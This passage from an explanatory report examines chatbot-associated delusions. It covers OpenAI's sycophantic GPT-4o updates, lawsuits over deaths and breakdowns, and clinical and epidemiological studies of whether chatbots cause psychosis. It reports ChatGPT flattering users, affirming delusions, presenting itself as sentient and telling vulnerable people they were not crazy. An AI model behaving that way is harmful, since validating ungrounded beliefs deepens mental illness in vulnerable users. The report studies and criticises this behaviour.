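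The New York Times found that OpenAI was aware of the problem almost three months before Futurism's article. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this "got it on our radar".

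However, there is little evidence that OpenAI knew how many people were having breakdowns. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Not knowing the scale is a poor excuse, because OpenAI had received warnings and, as Futurism had pointed out, could search its huge store of conversations for trouble.

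Some employees had worried about related harms much earlier. In 2020, many people fell in love with their chatbots on Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found some of the answers disturbing. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was concerned about emotionally vulnerable users in general, so her statement doesn't show that anyone predicted delusions specifically.

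The investigation also adds to OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update. Four employees said that trial users not only liked the new version but were more likely to come back to it daily. Before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version went too far in validating people and keeping them talking. These details are more direct evidence of a commercial motive than OpenAI's posts are, though OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

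OpenAI withdrew the April update and went back to a version from late March. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its improvements in maths, science and coding. This helps explain why withdrawing the April update didn't end the problem, and why ChatGPT was still praising Irwin's physics in May.

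OpenAI remained under commercial pressure after the safety changes. In mid-October, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By then the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

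### The end of GPT-4o and the safeguards of 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026. When it announced the removal on 29 January, the company said it had brought the model back the previous year because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style (OpenAI, 2026). According to The Decoder, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Business and education customers could use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, nearly ten months after Futurism's article, when OpenAI withdrew it from every plan. Outside developers could still build products on the model after the February withdrawal.

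Most of the safeguards for delusions that OpenAI had announced by late 2026 dated from autumn 2025. Under the company's written rules, its models should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. OpenAI had also promised that before releasing any new model, it would test it on mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a newer safeguard for warning signs spread across separate chats. ChatGPT can consult "safety summaries", which are short notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% in cases of harm to others.

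This work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it apparently wouldn't cover a man who spends weeks discussing his role as a messiah without mentioning violence or self-harm. Cross-chat memory could bring his mission into a new conversation, but the system designed to carry warnings would have no warning about him to pass on.

### The lawsuits

On 6 November 2025, lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Relatives brought four of them after the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The other plaintiffs, Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, sued over their own injuries. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, that he had found a mathematical formula that could break the internet.

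The suits treat ChatGPT as a defective product. They allege that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn users, and designed it to create dependence through memory, human-like mannerisms and sycophancy. The lawyers say that all seven cases, and the Raines' earlier one, involve GPT-4o. They also attribute "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, which is the lawyers' wording, not a doctor's diagnosis. The term fits Irwin's case much better than Adam Raine's, which the Times described as involving suicidal thoughts, without mentioning delusions. The descriptions of the suits come from a motion, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy published in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) with a reminder that such documents are partisan.

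The motion was to have one judge handle the cases together, and OpenAI supported it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted it on 3 February and covered twelve cases. One was John Jacquez's suit in Alameda County, which the order lists without describing his allegations. The judge decided the cases were complex and had enough in common to proceed together, but made no finding about whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

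One of the coordinated cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. A separate federal suit alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew wanted to assassinate him. The complaint says it eventually convinced him his mother was trying to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit. He ruled that the state case would not settle every claim in the federal one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

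Other plaintiffs made similar allegations during 2026:

- In April, a woman sued over a man she accused of stalking her, alleging that GPT-4o had driven his delusions. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said that it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said it had refused to act for months, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.
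- In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
- Another suit that month concerned an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT stoked her religious delusions, according to Harrison Dupré's *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (2026).

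OpenAI has publicly defended itself by saying that it trains its models to encourage people in distress to seek real-world help, and it repeated this in response to the Californian's suit, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). Altman has also said that serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". If that is right, it is more plausible that a plaintiff's illness had other causes. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI failed to warn people, because the company could have written a warning for exactly those users.

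Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight argue mainly that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was, and they list encouraging paranoia and delusions among its harms. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that four new private suits arrived the same day and that the lawyers expected them to join the coordinated cases. The state suits may depend less on proving what made a particular person ill, because they mainly concern what OpenAI told the public.

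The coordinated cases have moved slowly. In August 2026 Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). At the start of December, none of these suits had a reported verdict or a reported court finding that ChatGPT had caused or worsened a plaintiff's delusions.

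## Whether chatbots cause delusions, and how often

The lawsuits claim that ChatGPT caused or worsened particular people's delusions. That claim could mean several things, some much easier to show than others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a delusion its subject | Patients whose delusions are about chatbots |
| A chatbot makes an existing delusion worse | Records of a patient's beliefs before and during the conversations, and similar patients who didn't use a chatbot |
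| A chatbot triggers an episode in a vulnerable person | More episodes among vulnerable people who use chatbots heavily than among similar people who don't |
| A chatbot causes psychosis in a person without known risk | The same comparison among people whom doctors had checked for family history, drug use, lost sleep and other risks |

Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom of mental illness rather than a cause. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, quotes Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, and heavy chatbot use might be one too. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who thought coded messages in online media were guiding him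 on a mission. Six weeks of treatment had helped him little before his doctors learned that he was spending most evenings with a chatbot. Those conversations probably didn't start his illness.

### Delusions about new technology

Delusions about technology go back at least to 1919, when the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* places delusions about chatbots in this history. On this view, someone who became psychotic in 2025 might have delusions about ChatGPT simply because so many people were talking about it.

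Health records give this view some support. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with psychotic disorders whose chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse, and another 28 whose delusions involved AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use.

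Morrin points out, however, that a chatbot answers back. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) go further, suggesting that people may now be building delusions together with a technology, whereas earlier patients had delusions about one. They cite Stein-Erik Soelberg, who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies.

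*AI psychosis is not a new threat* concedes that a fluent system that responds to the user can seem authoritative or personal. The long history of such delusions explains why patients have delusions about chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbots' replies make those patients worse.

### Making an existing delusion worse

The most detailed evidence comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The Stanford-led team defined 28 kinds of message and used a Google model to label all the messages. In a sample of 560 labels, the model's label matched the majority view of human reviewers 77.9% of the time.

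Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of replies and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and express their attachment.

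These logs show that chatbots repeatedly agreed with delusions and added to them, but the logs are less useful for showing how this affected people. All 19 users had reported harm, and the team left out logs without signs of delusions, so it had no equally long conversations that ended well for comparison. It also had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. The paper classifies more than 70% of chatbot messages as sycophantic (more than 80%, according to its introduction), but its definition is broad and includes replies that merely summarise what the user said, as a good therapist often does.

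Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". It found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of the 38. Other patients seemed to benefit from using a chatbot, for example to understand their symptoms or to have company.

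Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. But the researchers say they have not shown a direct causal link. Østergaard still thinks the evidence is strong enough to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious. That seems sensible, because most people lose little by using chatbots less, and a relapse can be devastating.

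The Vanderbilt team also judged what part the chatbot had played in each of its 28 cases. In 18 it seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in six it had become the focus of the delusion. The raters judged that it had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and one case fitted none of their categories. They worked from clinical notes without the conversations, and Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

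### Triggering an episode

In August 2023 Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, though he had no cases at the time. By July 2025 he had seen enough reports to return to the idea in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025). He wanted clinicians to publish case reports, and researchers to interview patients and run experiments.

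Østergaard's *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) extends the hypothesis to mania. A chatbot can match an excited person's mood, follow every change of subject and keep going through the night. This could do harm through lost sleep even if the chatbot never endorsed a false belief.

Many of the cases that prompted this work came from the press. Morrin's team at King's College London reviewed 17 of them in 2025, and the version later published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* covers 20. Augustin and colleagues say that spiritual awakenings, sentient AI and romantic attachment kept coming up. In *Delusions by design?* (2026), Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues say only that conversations with chatbots "appear to amplify psychotic thinking". That caution is right, because a review of news stories has the same gaps as the stories. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026)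 warns that such reports may leave out details such as a family history of schizophrenia.

Doctors can provide some of the missing evidence. In August 2025, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, posted online that he had seen 12 people that year "hospitalized after losing touch with reality because of AI", as quoted in Dazed's *Wireborns echoborgs are AI chatbots making us delusional*. His post doesn't provide case histories that other doctors can examine, and it doesn't show that AI caused the hospitalizations.

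*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a single patient. "Ms. A" was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant, but had never been psychotic. She began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without proper sleep. During another sleepless night, she asked it to help her find a digital version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier.

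ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She persisted and told it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed traces he had left online, said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could talk to him. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

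Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in touch with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose mostly without its encouragement.

Augustin and colleagues list this case as showing a relapse after she returned to the chatbot. She did relapse then, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic, resumed a stimulant and slept badly. Pierre and colleagues say the second episode supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they think, based on the logs from before the first episode, that ChatGPT helped her delusions form. Both readings could be right. Lost sleep and a stimulant may have made her ready to believe something strange, and ChatGPT may have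 helped determine what she believed and how firmly.

It is harder to show that a chatbot has caused psychosis in someone with no known risk. Several people described in press reports had no psychiatric history, but Pierre and colleagues list many risks that may not appear in such a history, including recent trauma, cannabis, too much caffeine and a lifelong interest in the paranormal. The closest thing to clinical evidence is three Vanderbilt patients whom raters classified as "previously healthy" from notes. Of the 28 patients in the Vanderbilt group, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication.

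Seventeen of the 28, though, were in a first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues think people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, clinicians may ask more about a patient's recent habits at a first meeting, and so be more likely to hear about chatbot use.

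### Is it psychosis?

Any count of these cases depends on how a case is defined. Pierre called "delusional psychosis" an accurate term for the cases Futurism showed him, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Psychiatrists quoted in Wired in September 2025 said that most reported cases were not psychosis. The argument for their view is that psychosis usually involves more than delusions, while most of the cases in the press seem to involve delusions alone.

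Ms. A would probably meet the stricter definition, because she was disorganised and had racing thoughts. Other cases are less clear. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. He had delusions and slept badly but did not hallucinate, and his doctors still called it psychosis.

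The term "AI psychosis" also sounds like a diagnosis that names its cause, as "amphetamine psychosis" does. The UCSF psychiatrists prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because, as Sarma told López González, they don't know how AI and psychosis are connected. Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions", which refers to a symptom and doesn't imply a diagnosis.

These cases are still serious, since a person can lose a job or a marriage because of a delusion even without hallucinations. But they are hard to compare with official figures for psychosis, because those figures count only people who meet the criteria for a disorder.

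### How many people?

The largest number in this debate comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, the figure given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

OpenAI estimated that 560,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week, whatever the cause. Some may have been ill for years before they used ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people, which would be 2.4 million in a group of 800 million, so OpenAI could have found this many users with signs even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

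The estimate could also be far off in either direction. OpenAI was looking for something rare, so even a small error rate matters. If its method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would add about 400,000 people to the count. The method would miss anyone who was psychotic but didn't show it in the chat.

A better starting point for thinking about cause is the base rate, the rate at which people would become psychotic anyway. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled international studies in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million people would have about 213,000 new cases a year, or 4,100 a week. This estimate is rough because rates vary with age and country, and ChatGPT's users don't represent the world's population.

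Many of those people would be using ChatGPT as they became ill, and some would tell it about their delusions. If just one in a hundred did so and received replies like those Futurism published, there would be more than 2,000 cases a year that looked like AI psychosis, even if the replies had no effect on anyone's health. The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases by November 2025. The number of such cases would also rise as chatbots became more popular, whether or not psychosis became more common, so even a large number of them can't show that psychosis has increased.

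It can't rule one out either. Suppose ChatGPT raised the number of new cases among its users by 5%. More than 10,000 extra people would fall ill every year, but a clinic that normally saw 20 new patients would see 21, and nobody there would notice.

Bergson and colleagues say that their figure, 28 patients or 0.013% of those receiving mental health care, "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages, so we can learn very little from how close the percentages are.

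It would help to compare people who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and used a questionnaire about unusual experiences to sort them into higher and lower risk of psychosis. The two groups were about equally likely to have tried a chatbot, but among those who had, 22.0% of the higher-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the lower-risk group. The higher-risk users were also about twice as likely to regard it as a therapist (46.5% against 22.0%).

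In the higher-risk group, 17.0% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3.1% of the lower-risk group. Part of this difference is unsurprising, since the researchers had grouped people by their unusual experiences and then asked about unusual experiences with AI. They also surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether heavy use came before or after the odd beliefs. The survey suggests that the people most at risk from a sycophantic chatbot are among the heaviest chatbot users.

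A March 2025 study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to an experiment, although it measured loneliness and dependence, not delusions. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how long to use it. The heaviest users did worst, but this may be because lonely people chose to talk more.

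A study of delusions would face the same difficulty, and researchers could hardly assign vulnerable people to weeks of conversation with a chatbot that agrees with everything. They could instead record young people's beliefs, sleep and drug use before any became heavy chatbot users, then follow them for years to see who fell ill. There are about 27 new cases a year per 100,000 people, so the study would need very many volunteers, or a smaller group already known to be at high risk.
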